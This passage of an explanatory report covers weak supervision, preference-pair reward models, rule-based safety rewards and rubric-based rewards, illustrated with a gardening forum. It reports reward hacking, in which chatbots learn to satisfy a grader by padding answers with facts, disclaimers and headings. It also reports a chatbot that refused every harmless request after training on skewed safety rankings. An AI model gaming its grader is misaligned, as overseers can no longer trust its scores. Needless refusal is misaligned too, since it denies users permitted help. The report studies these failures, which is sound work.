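| Banking77 (accuracy) | 62 | 0.236 | 0.565 |
| | 250 | 0.571 | 0.752 |
| | 1,000 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| Amazon31 (accuracy) | 363 | 0.660 | 0.685 |
| | 1,451 | 0.736 | 0.743 |
| Claude9 (F1, averaged over classes) | 50 | 0.165 | 0.345 |
| | 200 | 0.347 | 0.582 |

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels for Banking77 is only 13 per class, close to the ten per class at which direct training usually did better in the earlier study. The crossover point also doesn't show how large the benefit is. On Amazon31 it lies beyond 1,000 labels, but by then the functions were adding only about one point of accuracy.

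Claude9 is a stronger case for labelling functions. More than 90% of its sentences contain no unfair clause, so a small random sample has few examples of each kind of unfair clause. In separate measurements with 200 labels, the two approaches had almost the same accuracy, 0.914 and 0.913, because accuracy mostly reflects the harmless sentences.

Better functions also moved the crossover, so a benchmark result depends partly on the skill of whoever wrote them. With advice from a neuroscience student, the team rewrote the functions for chemicals and proteins, for example to check how far apart the two names were. Precision rose from 55% to 63%, and the crossover measured by F1 moved from about 800 labels to 1,600.

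### Comparisons from 2026

Language models have since made both functions and labels cheaper to produce. In *EvoPool*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write labelling functions over several rounds. The system uses a small labelled set to find classes where the functions do badly, request new functions and discard any that don't help. It then learns from the same labels how to combine the functions' votes with information from the text.

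Xu and colleagues compared the result with training directly on the small labelled set. With Qwen3-1.7B as the final model, the average F1 across classes rose from 0.28 to 0.54 on chemicals and proteins, and from 0.65 to 0.83 on checking claims against evidence. These gains probably overstate what the functions contributed. On chemicals and proteins, a text-only version of the labelling system scored about 0.46, compared with 0.58 for the full system. Some of the directly trained models also seem to have failed to learn. On Banking77, Qwen scored 0.07, while the larger Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.51 when trained on the same labels. The researchers did not repeat their runs to measure how much scores vary by chance.

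EvoPool doesn't refute the objection from 2023, since it depends on clean labels throughout. But it suggests that a few hundred of these labels can be used to find which rules are missing, as well as to train a model directly.

*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a paper on international accounting standards, trained one stage of a model on either 1,616 human-approved pairs or 4,930 pairs on which three language models agreed. One version of the model scored higher with the human labels on regulations that appeared in training (6.2 against 4.7), but higher with the language models' labels on new regulations (40.0 against 36.0). The confidence intervals overlapped, but with only 25 new regulations in the test, they would probably overlap even if one source were noticeably better.

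Automatically generated labels can also limit the final model's performance. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) examined labels from a vision-language model on three sets of medical images. These labels helped when expert labels were scarce. Once there were enough expert labels to match the vision-language model, its errors limited performance, and a larger final model could not overcome that limit. The researchers also warn that a good average can hide harm to one class, such as healthy patients.

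### Choosing between rules and hand labels

For the forum, the fairest comparison is between functions and hand labelling that take the same amount of work. Suppose writing and repairing functions takes 20 hours, and three panellists each spend one minute on a comment. In 20 hours of combined work, the panel could label 400 comments. If one comment in ten is an attack, a random sample of 400 contains about 40 attacks, which is close to the number at which functions added little in the older benchmarks. If attacks were much rarer, the sample would contain only a few.

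The moderators can make the choice as follows, keeping the hidden test set out of training:

1. Collect 400 panel verdicts and train a pre-trained model on 200 of them, then on all 400. The improvement gives a rough idea of what more verdicts would add.
2. Train another copy of the model on the functions' soft labels and then on the same 400 verdicts.
3. Keep the functions if they improve the model by more than another 20 hours of verdicts probably would.

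Hand labelling will probably work better for a forum with one stable rule, two labels and reasonably common violations. Labelling functions become more attractive when there are many categories, when violations are rare, when each judgement needs an expensive expert, or when the forum expects to reuse the functions. Zhang and colleagues reused English functions on Chinese and Japanese requests by machine-translating the requests first. Direct training needed more than 1,000 labels in each language to match their performance.

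Hand labelling can also be combined with labelling functions, since the comments that the panel labels differently from the functions are valuable training examples. As with the gold set, the moderators should include some randomly chosen comments among those they label.

These break-even points come mostly from factual tasks, such as identifying a news topic or a chemical relationship. Claude9, which applies a legal standard of fairness, is closest to the forum's problem, but it is one dataset with 200 clean labels. Functions that detect the signs of a violation may consistently flag comments that people would excuse, as factual labels did in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment. More unlabelled comments would not correct that error, so hand labels may overtake functions sooner than in the benchmarks when the task is to apply a norm.

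## Labelling which of two chatbot answers is better

Suppose the gardening forum adds a chatbot that answers members' questions. Most of its answers will keep the rule, so verdicts of "attack" and "no attack" would teach it little about giving good advice. Developers therefore often use preference pairs, which record which of two answers is better. A member might ask, "My neighbour says to prune roses in July. Is he right?", and the chatbot might produce two drafts:

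- "Not for most roses. Late winter is usually better."
- "No, and only an idiot would say so."

If a labeller picks the first draft, the pair records the choice but not the reason for it. The first draft is more polite, more useful and slightly longer, and any of these could explain the choice. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that a single choice compresses judgements about helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity. The choice can also be mistaken. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

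### How a reward model learns from pairs

Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two answers' scores, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into a probability:

*P*(answer 1 is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

The loss is −log *P* for the answer that the labeller chose.

| Chosen answer's score minus the other's | Probability given to the label | Loss |
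|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Training raises the score of the answer labelled better relative to the score of the other. It uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A reward model can therefore rank two insulting drafts correctly even if its scores don't show that both break the forum's rule.

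With a soft label *q*, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log(*q* / (1 − *q*)). This difference is 2.2 for a label of 0.90 but only 0.12 for a label of 0.53. Soft labels protect the reward model in this way only if the label model's probabilities are well calibrated.

### An early test with simple functions

A labelling function for pairs takes two answers and votes for one of them or abstains. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) tested on four datasets whether such functions could extend a small set of labelled pairs.

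| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers, who chose the more helpful and less harmful answer | About 169,000 pairs |
| MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students with relevant expertise | About 3,300 samples |
| UB (UltraFeedback) | GPT-4, through an overall score | 64,000 prompts |
| UBP (UltraFeedback, recalculated) | GPT-4, through the average of its ratings for separate qualities | Drawn from the same source |

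The researchers compared preferred and rejected answers in a labelled part of each dataset, usually a tenth, and turned the differences into labelling functions. They measured reading ease with the Flesch formula, which is based on word and sentence length, and word variety by dividing the number of different words by the total. They scored sentiment with a dictionary-based tool. They also used GPT-4 to generate ideas for patterns of expression that might be more common in good or bad answers, such as lists of pros and cons or admissions of uncertainty.

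This table shows how often each function's votes matched the original labels.

| The function votes for the answer with | HH-RLHF | MT-Bench | UB | UBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More text | 52.4% | 70.0% | 57.0% | 67.4% |
| Lower reading ease | 52.7% | 60.5% | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Less varied words | 53.7% | 61.7% | 53.9% | 63.9% |
| More positive sentiment | 52.4% | 59.4% | 55.1% | 55.9% |
| More numbers | 53.3% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 71.7% |
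| Better-scoring expressions | 54.4% | 58.5% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Fewer offensive words | 60.0% | – | – | – |
| Fewer harmful words | 57.8% | – | – | – |
| Fewer "bad" (mostly vulgar) words | 57.3% | – | – | – |
| *Snorkel label model, all votes combined* | 53.2% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 66.0% |

Random guessing would be right on 50% of pairs. On HH-RLHF, no labelling function exceeded 60% accuracy, and the most accurate one voted on only 1.3% of pairs. The label model was right on 53.0% of the HH-RLHF pairs outside the labelled part.

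Combining the votes achieved little on the other datasets too. On MT-Bench, the length function voted on 95% of pairs. With random guesses on the rest, it would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than the label model. The functions also overlap heavily, because a longer answer repeats more words and has room for more numbers. This breaks the label model's assumption that their errors are independent, which probably explains why the model was far too confident. In one HH-RLHF run, it assigned at least 90% confidence to 67,176 of 137,484 pairs. If that confidence had been justified, its overall accuracy would have been about 70% even with random guesses on the remaining pairs.

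Hauptvogel and colleagues attribute the poor result on HH-RLHF to the complexity of human judgement, which simple rules capture less well than they capture GPT-4's judgement. But people also judged the answers in MT-Bench, where length worked best. Those answers came from six models of different strength, including GPT-4, so length may partly have been a sign of which model wrote an answer.

### What the weak labels added

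The researchers then trained reward models based on DeBERTa V3, a language model suited to classifying text. They trained one version only on the originally labelled pairs, and others also on pairs labelled by the label model, usually after removing the less certain ones with a confidence cut-off. MT-Bench was too small to divide further, so they had two language models write answers to about 24,200 new prompts and labelled those.

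| Dataset | Original labels | F1 without weak labels | Best F1 with weak labels | Weak labels in the best run | F1 with all weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.50 | 57.65 | 956 | 52.09 |
| | 7,236 | 56.14 | 56.01 | 988 | 51.61 |
| | 2,895 | 53.78 | 54.69 | 2,432 | 52.15 |
| | 1,448 | 53.14 | 54.06 | 1,051 | 51.74 |
| UB | 4,838 | 64.30 | 64.73 | 476 | 58.30 |
| | 968 | 58.12 | 60.77 | 2,106 | 58.81 |
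| UBP | 5,726 | 71.60 | 73.51 | 692 | 65.61 |
| | 1,146 | 65.11 | 68.28 | 453 | 64.54 |
| MT-Bench | 898 | 71.23 | 78.24 | 16,622 | 75.97 |

On HH-RLHF, weak labels helped only when there were fewer than 3,000 human labels, and then they raised F1 by less than a point. That gain may be due to chance, since with 1,448 human labels, adding 871 weak labels lowered F1 to 52.97 and adding 1,051 raised it to 54.06. When the researchers added every weak label to the largest human set, weak labels outnumbered human ones nine to one, and the reward model did about as well as the label model that had produced the weak labels.

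The largest gain, seven points, is on MT-Bench, but its evaluation set has only 386 items, so the gain amounts to about 27 items. Sampling error could move a single score by four points in either direction. All 13 runs with weak labels beat the one run without them, by three points on average, but their scores varied between 71.7 and 78.2 with no steady trend. The best-run column is also biased upward for every dataset, because the researchers picked each best run by its score on the evaluation set.

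### Predicting a preference and stating a reason for it

The functions may teach a model to favour features that accompany preferred answers but aren't why people preferred them. The length function votes for the longer answer because longer answers won more often in the sample. Few people would give length itself as their reason, but they may have wanted a fuller explanation, which takes more words. The sentiment function has a similar problem, since a cheerful tone may accompany helpful advice without making it helpful. The reading-ease function votes for the answer that is harder to read, which hardly anyone would write into a standard for chatbots.

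One way to separate predictors from reasons is to change the feature and keep everything else the same. If the forum's chatbot added three pleasant sentences about summer to "No, and only an idiot would say so", the length and sentiment functions would both switch their votes to that draft. The draft would still call the neighbour an idiot, so a function that votes against personal attacks, which are what the forum objects to, would not switch.

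Hauptvogel and colleagues had to choose between the two approaches because of their word lists. In HH-RLHF, words from their list of harmful words appeared 616 times in preferred answers and 779 times in rejected ones. In the UBP data, which GPT-4 had judged, they appeared 317 times in preferred answers and 238 times in rejected ones. A developer who wanted only to predict GPT-4's choices could have written a function that votes for the answer with more harmful words.

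The researchers declined to write a function for this pattern, saying they did not expect it to hold in new data. This is plausible, because the words were rare and the counts were not adjusted for the preferred answers' greater length. But they were less cautious elsewhere. On UB they wrote a function for sentiment, trusting the label model to handle a weak signal, although the difference between preferred and rejected answers was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.84). They also wrote three functions against bad words for HH-RLHF, where the pattern fitted the dataset's aim of harmless answers. They seem to have chosen which patterns to turn into rules according to their own view of a good answer.

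That was probably the right decision, but it means the labels no longer just extend GPT-4's preferences. Anyone who uses them should know where the developers overrode the data.

### The answer "1867"

One HH-RLHF prompt is "Find the year Nebraska joined the union". The human labeller preferred "1867", which is correct, but the label model ranked "What year?" higher.

Hauptvogel and colleagues don't list the votes, but "What year?" is the longer answer. They blame the lack of any function that checks facts, and suggest adding one that queries a database or a language model, at a higher cost. Reweighting the existing functions could not solve the problem, because they compare the two answers without using the question. "1867" and "1876" have the same length, count of numbers and sentiment, so every function would treat the right year and the wrong one alike.

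Another error shows that a feature can count in an answer's favour in one conversation and against it in another. When a user asked how to reach the dark web, one answer was long and detailed and the other was short and direct. The label model chose the long one with high confidence, but the human labeller chose the short one.

### Programs that score answers

*Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) introduces PAJAMA, the closest successor to this work, in which a language model writes the labelling functions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs guided by ten criteria, such as relevance, coherence and density of evidence. Each program scores both answers and votes for the higher-scoring one, or abstains if the scores are close. PAJAMA keeps the programs that do best on a small labelled set and combines their votes with a Snorkel-type label model.

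PAJAMA matched the label on 88.8% and 81.1% of pairs in two datasets labelled by GPT-4, and on 72.2% in MultiPref, where the label is the majority verdict of four people. GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, also scored lower on MultiPref, at 75.6% compared with about 97% on the other two. The researchers had removed ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, so these figures are little evidence of how well either method handles contested judgements.

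They also trained reward models on 20,000 pairs from each of the two GPT-4 datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons.

| Source of the pairs | Labels | Labelling cost | RewardBench average | "Chat Hard" category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | $364 | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| | PAJAMA | $7 | 55.8% | 30.0% |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | $296 | 57.5% | 38.8% |
| | PAJAMA | $6 | 61.6% | 44.5% |

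The programs' labels gave better average scores for about a fiftieth of the price. But on Chat Hard, which includes pairs that its makers designed to mislead, all four models scored below the 50% that guessing would get. A model that scores 30% is relying on something that tends to favour the worse answer.

PAJAMA's criteria sound like reasons to prefer an answer, but its programs still measure surface signs of quality. The check for factual reliability is whether an answer contains citations, names, dates and numbers, and a suggested check for relevance is how many words the answer shares with the question. "What year?" again scores higher than "1867" on that count, because it repeats the word "year".

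Huang and colleagues tested for this problem by changing only the surface of an answer. Adding headings, bullet points and emojis changed 23% of verdicts, and adding fake or irrelevant citations changed 20%. A coding agent then edited the programs, for instance to remove bonuses for numbered lists, and the figures fell to 14% and 17%. However, the decorated answer won slightly more often after the edits (53% of the time, up from 49%).

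### Preferring the larger model's answer

A much simpler heuristic has had more success. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) labelled pairs solely by preferring the answer from the larger of two related models. These labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs.

They used the pairs to train the chatbot Tülu 3 by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. Its average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's original data, which was made with much stronger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o's judgements, gave 63.0. Replacing the size rule's labels with GPT-4o's gave 62.9.

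Later results are more mixed. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), five such pairings of models raised the average score of one small chatbot by only 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 for an existing mixed dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025) combined size-based pairs with pairs judged by a GPT model and found that the two improved different skills.

No one prefers an answer because a larger model wrote it, so this rule is also a predictor. The chatbot has no access to which model wrote an answer, so it has to learn from differences in the text, which are sometimes in quality and sometimes in length. In a fifth of Olmo 3's size-based pairs, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens (words or parts of words) longer.

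In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues took a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. It then wrote 81.1 on average, making nearly every word a heading. When both training answers had three headings, the number barely changed from 5.9. The model had learned to keep adding headings with no stopping point, although no training answer had more than three. A labelling function that always votes for the longer answer could have a similar effect, since it sets no upper limit on length.

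The later work shows that cheap rules can match a language model's labels on some general benchmarks. It gives less support for using such rules to encode norms, because its main comparisons are with other models' judgements or with scores for skills such as mathematics and following instructions.

### Using predictors without making them the standard

Predictors can still help when people supply the labels. Oprea and Bâra gave reward models each answer's length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and signs of refusal, as well as the text. The AUC on HH-RLHF rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Each feature had little effect alone, but they were useful together. The human choices determined whether a long answer or a refusal counted as good in a given context.

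Developers can also weaken the correlation between a predictor and the label by adding pairs in which the predictor favours the worse answer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reversed the size rule by pairing deliberately bad answers from a stronger model with good answers from a weaker one. The forum could do the same with length by pairing long, cheerful drafts that insult the neighbour with short, polite drafts that answer the question. The panel's labels on those pairs would give the reward model evidence that neither length nor cheerfulness excuses an insult.

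## Rewarding a chatbot rule by rule

A reward model trained on preference pairs has to infer why one answer is better than another. Developers who already have written rules can instead check each answer against them during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a chatbot writes answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's version of this method. OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since it launched GPT-4.

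The checks closely resemble labelling functions. Each is a small written test that a team can read and change separately, and a weighted sum combines the results. But the results go straight into the chatbot's reward and are never stored as labels. The weights also come from a ranking that the team states, whereas a label model infers them from agreement between functions. The forum's functions D and E outvoted the rule because they agreed about swearing, but that agreement would not increase their weights here.

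### From policies to yes-or-no statements

The method starts from a content policy, which defines which requests are unsafe, and a behaviour policy, which sets out how the chatbot should respond to each kind of request. The experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and used three types of response.

| Response | Example of a request | Ideal answer |
|---|---|---|
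| Hard refusal | Instructions for a crime | A short apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help |
| Soft refusal | A user says they want to harm themselves | An apology that acknowledges the user's feelings, gentle encouragement to seek help, and no methods |
| Comply | A request to classify a hateful text | A full answer |

Mu and colleagues assume that the people concerned have already deliberated and agreed on both policies. The method therefore applies a norm but does not determine who should write it.

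The researchers broke the behaviour policy into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgemental". They had observed that language models classify more accurately when asked one narrow question than when rating an answer against a whole policy. A grader reads the request and the answer and replies "yes" or "no" to each proposition. The system records the probability of "yes", so a doubtful case gets a score near 0.5, whereas a labelling function might abstain.

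The researchers labelled 518 synthetic answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. They then measured how often graders of four sizes agreed with those labels.

| Grader | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 44% |
| Small | 68% |
| Medium | 75% |
| Large | 94% |

The smallest grader did worse than chance. The largest recognised insulting language 99% of the time, but was right only 83% of the time about whether an answer was complete and accurate. These figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers tuned the instructions on the same answers.

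### Fitting the weights to a ranking

Rules then state which combinations of propositions are better than others. This is a simplified version:

| Rank | If the chatbot should refuse | If the chatbot should comply |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | It refuses without judging the user | It gives a helpful answer |
| Less good | It refuses but judges the user | It answers unhelpfully |
| Unacceptable | It complies | It refuses |

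The full system has five ranks, including one for nonsensical answers and one for disallowed content. It multiplies the probabilities of the relevant propositions to estimate how likely an answer is to belong to each rank, and uses these estimates as additional scores.

To fit the weights, the researchers needed answers whose ranking they already knew, so they had a language model write them. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the model wrote one ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgemental tone, and one answer with disallowed content. The researchers did this for about 6,700 prompts. Automatic checks tested whether each answer had the intended traits, and the model wrote a new answer when one failed. Some of these checks used the same propositions as the reward, so if the grader misclassified answers as judgemental or not, the examples could contain the same errors.

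The total reward for an answer is

*R* = *h* + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … + *w*ₙφₙ

where *h* is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a probability from the grader and each *w* is its weight. For every pair of answers with different ranks, the loss is

max(0, 1 + *R*(worse answer) − *R*(better answer))

The loss is zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a few minutes. Around 300 prompts per type were enough.

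### A worked example

Suppose the forum's policy requires its chatbot to answer questions without attacking anyone or lecturing the member who asked. A member asks whether a neighbour is right to prune roses in July, and the chatbot writes three drafts.

| Draft | Helpfulness | Attacks a person | Lectures the member | Answers the question | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, and only an idiot would say so. Prune in late winter, just above an outward-facing bud." | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | −1.25 |
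| "You should look these things up. Late winter suits most roses. Cut above a bud." | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| "Not for most roses. Late winter is usually better." | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.72 |

The helpfulness model scores the insulting draft highest because that draft gives the most detail. The policy's ranking is the reverse, so with all weights at zero the loss is 1.5 for each neighbouring pair and 2.0 for the pair of insulting and polite drafts. If fitting produces weights of −4 for attacking a person, −2 for lecturing and +1 for answering, the insulting draft scores 2.0 − 4 × 0.95 − 2 × 0.20 + 0.95 = −1.25. The new totals reverse the helpfulness model's order, and every gap is above one point, so the loss is zero.

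A high enough helpfulness score can still outweigh the rule against attacks. The insulting draft would rank above the polite one if its helpfulness score were above 4.97, just as enough "attack" votes can outweigh an exception in a label model. The ranking also records only the order of the drafts. The loss sets the same target lead of one point for polite over lecturing as for lecturing over insulting, even if an insult is ten times as bad as a lecture by the forum's standards.

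### The suicide hotline and the missing refusals

In one of OpenAI's experiments, annotators ranked answers to requests about self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues use this case to show that annotators rely on their own assumptions when instructions are incomplete. With rule-based rewards, the team can fill in what is missing by changing a proposition or a rule and refitting the weights.

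Under the published rules, an ideal soft refusal provides no links or other resources. This rule removes the US number, but it also counts against a chatbot that gives a local number to a user who has said where they live. People who work in crisis care may object to the rule.

Human rankings caused a second problem that nobody noticed until training had finished. The researchers had told annotators to collect varied answers, but hadn't said how often the answers to a harmless request should include a refusal as a bad example. Only a third of these sets of answers included one. The reward model's data therefore contained too few refusals ranked low, and the chatbot trained with it refused every harmless request in the evaluation, even though the human safety rankings made up only 1% of that data.

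The researchers fixed the data by replacing one answer in each of these sets with a refusal. A rule-based reward avoids this failure because it penalises a needless refusal whenever the chatbot produces one, however rare such refusals were in earlier data.

### How well the rules worked

The main test compared three large chatbots. The first was trained only on helpfulness data, the second on that data plus the repaired human rankings, and the third on that data plus synthetic examples and rule-based rewards. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The prompts included 283 that a chatbot should answer and 70 that it should refuse.

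| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety rankings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here combines the two percentages. The lead over human rankings is large compared with the reported errors. The lead over the helpful-only chatbot is only 1.3 points, and each score has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8, so this lead could easily be due to chance.

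The helpful-only chatbot looks much worse on dangerous requests. On 790 real prompts that a filter had marked as unsafe, 69% of its answers contained no disallowed content, compared with 96% for rule-based rewards and almost 100% for human rankings. Those figures come from the same propositions used in training. Measured with Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, they were 86%, 95% and 99%, so the helpful-only chatbot was still the worst, but by less. A company that considers one dangerous answer worse than several needless refusals might prefer the human rankings, despite their lower F1.

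Further experiments, on medium-sized chatbots, varied one part of the system at a time:

- Larger graders led to fewer needless refusals, while safety stayed about the same. On harmless requests, the reward built on the smallest grader placed a flawed answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons, and the reward built on the largest did so in 1.5%.
- Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human rankings reduced needless refusals by 16 percentage points.
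- A chatbot whose human safety data was cut to 518 answers did slightly worse on both safety and needless refusals than one trained with the rules.
- Training on the ideal synthetic answers without the rule-based reward improved safety only moderately.
- Weights that the researchers set by hand generally caused more needless refusals than fitted ones, although they could make the chatbot safer.
- Raising the share of prompts that call for a refusal made the chatbot safer and also more likely to refuse harmless requests.

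The last result means that the mix of training prompts affects how strict the chatbot becomes, even if nobody changes a rule.

Mu and colleagues restrict their claims to behaviour that a team can break down into explicit, easily judged statements. They expect more difficulty with tasks such as writing a good essay, and suggest using rules for clear requirements and human preferences for the rest. They also warn that replacing human supervision with a grader may magnify the grader's biases.

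The categories can become outdated. OpenAI later dropped the binary choice between complying and refusing when it trained GPT-5. Its newer method, safe-completion training, encourages the chatbot to be more careful with potentially unsafe content even when it complies.

### Who judges each rule

An earlier system relied on people for these judgements. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Participants received one rule at a time, tried to make Sparrow break it and then said whether it had. A reward model learned to predict their answers. When participants tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

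Sparrow's training averaged the scores for all the rules, rescaled the average and added it to a preference score. With 23 rules, a clear breach of one lowers the average by only about 0.04 before rescaling, whether the breach is a threat or a minor slip. The fitted weights in OpenAI's method can penalise the two by different amounts.

Collecting human judgements can also expose people to distressing material, a problem that using a grader avoids. To protect participants, Glaese and colleagues collected less data for some rules, including those on insults and stereotypes. Sparrow did not improve on these rules, and the researchers suggest that having less data was one reason. A forum that wants a chatbot to avoid insults would face the same problem if it asked volunteers to provoke the chatbot into insulting them.

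*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the opposite approach, in which people write a few broad principles and a language model judges answers by them. For each pair of answers, the system draws one of 16 principles at random. One principle is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The model's probabilities for the two answers become a soft label, and a reward model trains on about 183,000 such pairs together with human judgements of helpfulness. Crowd workers rated the resulting chatbots as significantly less harmful than chatbots trained on human feedback.

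*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines how short the list of principles can be. It compares a reward model trained on principles that discourage specific traits, such as a stated desire for power, with one trained on the general idea of doing what is best for humanity. The general version was only slightly worse at discouraging those traits, and it was better at detecting ordinary harmful content than a reward model trained on human feedback. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

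This is good evidence that a capable model can apply a vague norm in ways its developers approve of, but the developers know less about which norm it is applying. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a very short constitution leaves important normative questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model will take the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour the perspectives most common in it. If the forum's only principle were "be a good neighbour", its members could not tell in advance whether swearing at slugs was allowed.

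### Choosing different rules for each pair

Another difficulty is that most rules in a long, detailed list are irrelevant to any one answer. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair of answers, their system applies only five. It selects rules on which the two answers' scores differ most, with a bonus for rules related to the prompt, and chooses the answer with the higher average score.

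To avoid scoring every pair on all 100 rules, the researchers trained a small language model to predict which five the method would pick. They then used the chosen rules to label 1,000 pairs, trained a reward model on those labelled pairs, and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench.

| How the training pairs got their labels | "Do Not Answer" (136 pairs) | "Should Respond" (250 pairs) | Overall safety score |
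|---|---|---|---|
| Five rules chosen for each pair | 91.2 | 93.2 | 95.1 |
| All 100 rules | 81.6 | 95.6 | 93.9 |
| Five random rules for each pair | 79.9 | 95.4 | 93.3 |
| Five rules chosen by GPT-4 | 75.7 | 96.4 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4's direct preference | 79.4 | 96.0 | 93.4 |

The overall gain came with a shift towards refusal. The chosen rules produced the best score on questions a chatbot should refuse and the worst on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The refusal is the correct choice in four of the test's five sets, which hold 490 of its 740 pairs, so the test rewards this shift. The same thing happened when Li and colleagues relabelled pairs from HH-RLHF. With 5,000 pairs, their labels gave a higher overall score than the human ones (93.7 against 91.2) but a lower score on harmless questions (89.6 against 94.0).

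The researchers prove, within their mathematical model, that choosing the rules with the largest differences reveals the most about the true preference. In practice, a large difference may concern something minor. Two drafts about roses could differ more on "recommends wearing gloves" than on "attacks a person". The system also gives each chosen rule equal weight. A forum using this method would have to make sure its main prohibition is always among the five chosen rules.

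### Chatbots that learn to satisfy the grader

Rubric-based rewards, which several teams adopted in 2025 and 2026, extend this idea by giving every prompt its own list of criteria. A grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. Developers use these rewards for medical advice, scientific explanations and other tasks with no single correct answer.

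In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rising score means better answers. They trained the same chatbot with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then graded the answers with the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had started to credit and counted how many of them all three outside models rejected.

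| Subject | Weak grader, start of training | Weak grader, end of training | Strong grader, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak grader, most of what the chatbot learned late in training was how to earn credit it didn't deserve. The strong grader reduced the problem without removing it. Both graders made similar kinds of mistakes:

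- They credited an answer that met only part of a criterion. If the forum required a pruning month and a reason, "late winter" alone might pass.
- They treated something as stated when the answer only implied it.
- They accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point.

Better grading doesn't help when the rubric leaves something out. In medicine, three models judging with the rubric preferred the chatbot trained with the strong grader to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained chatbot gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

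A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% depended on correctness or on avoiding something. A chatbot can satisfy such rubrics by adding facts, disclaimers and headings. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and their outside judges are also language models, which may make the same mistakes as the training graders.

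By contrast, most of OpenAI's rules for a hard refusal list things that the answer must not contain. OpenAI also uses them alongside a helpfulness score. But the main experiments used each safety prompt only once during reinforcement learning, so they show little about what a chatbot would learn from much longer training on the same rules. Even broad principles can produce formulaic answers under heavy training. Overtrained chatbots in *Constitutional AI* told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most of the hostile prompts.

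Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, followed the decline in more detail. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then tested it on a different set of medical questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much to run, also graded the test answers. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. A fixed bias in either grader could explain a constant gap between the scores, but not why one rose while the other fell.

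Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the chatbot can't rely on any one criterion. All answers to the same prompt are still scored on the same criteria. Leaving out about half of each rubric raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy.

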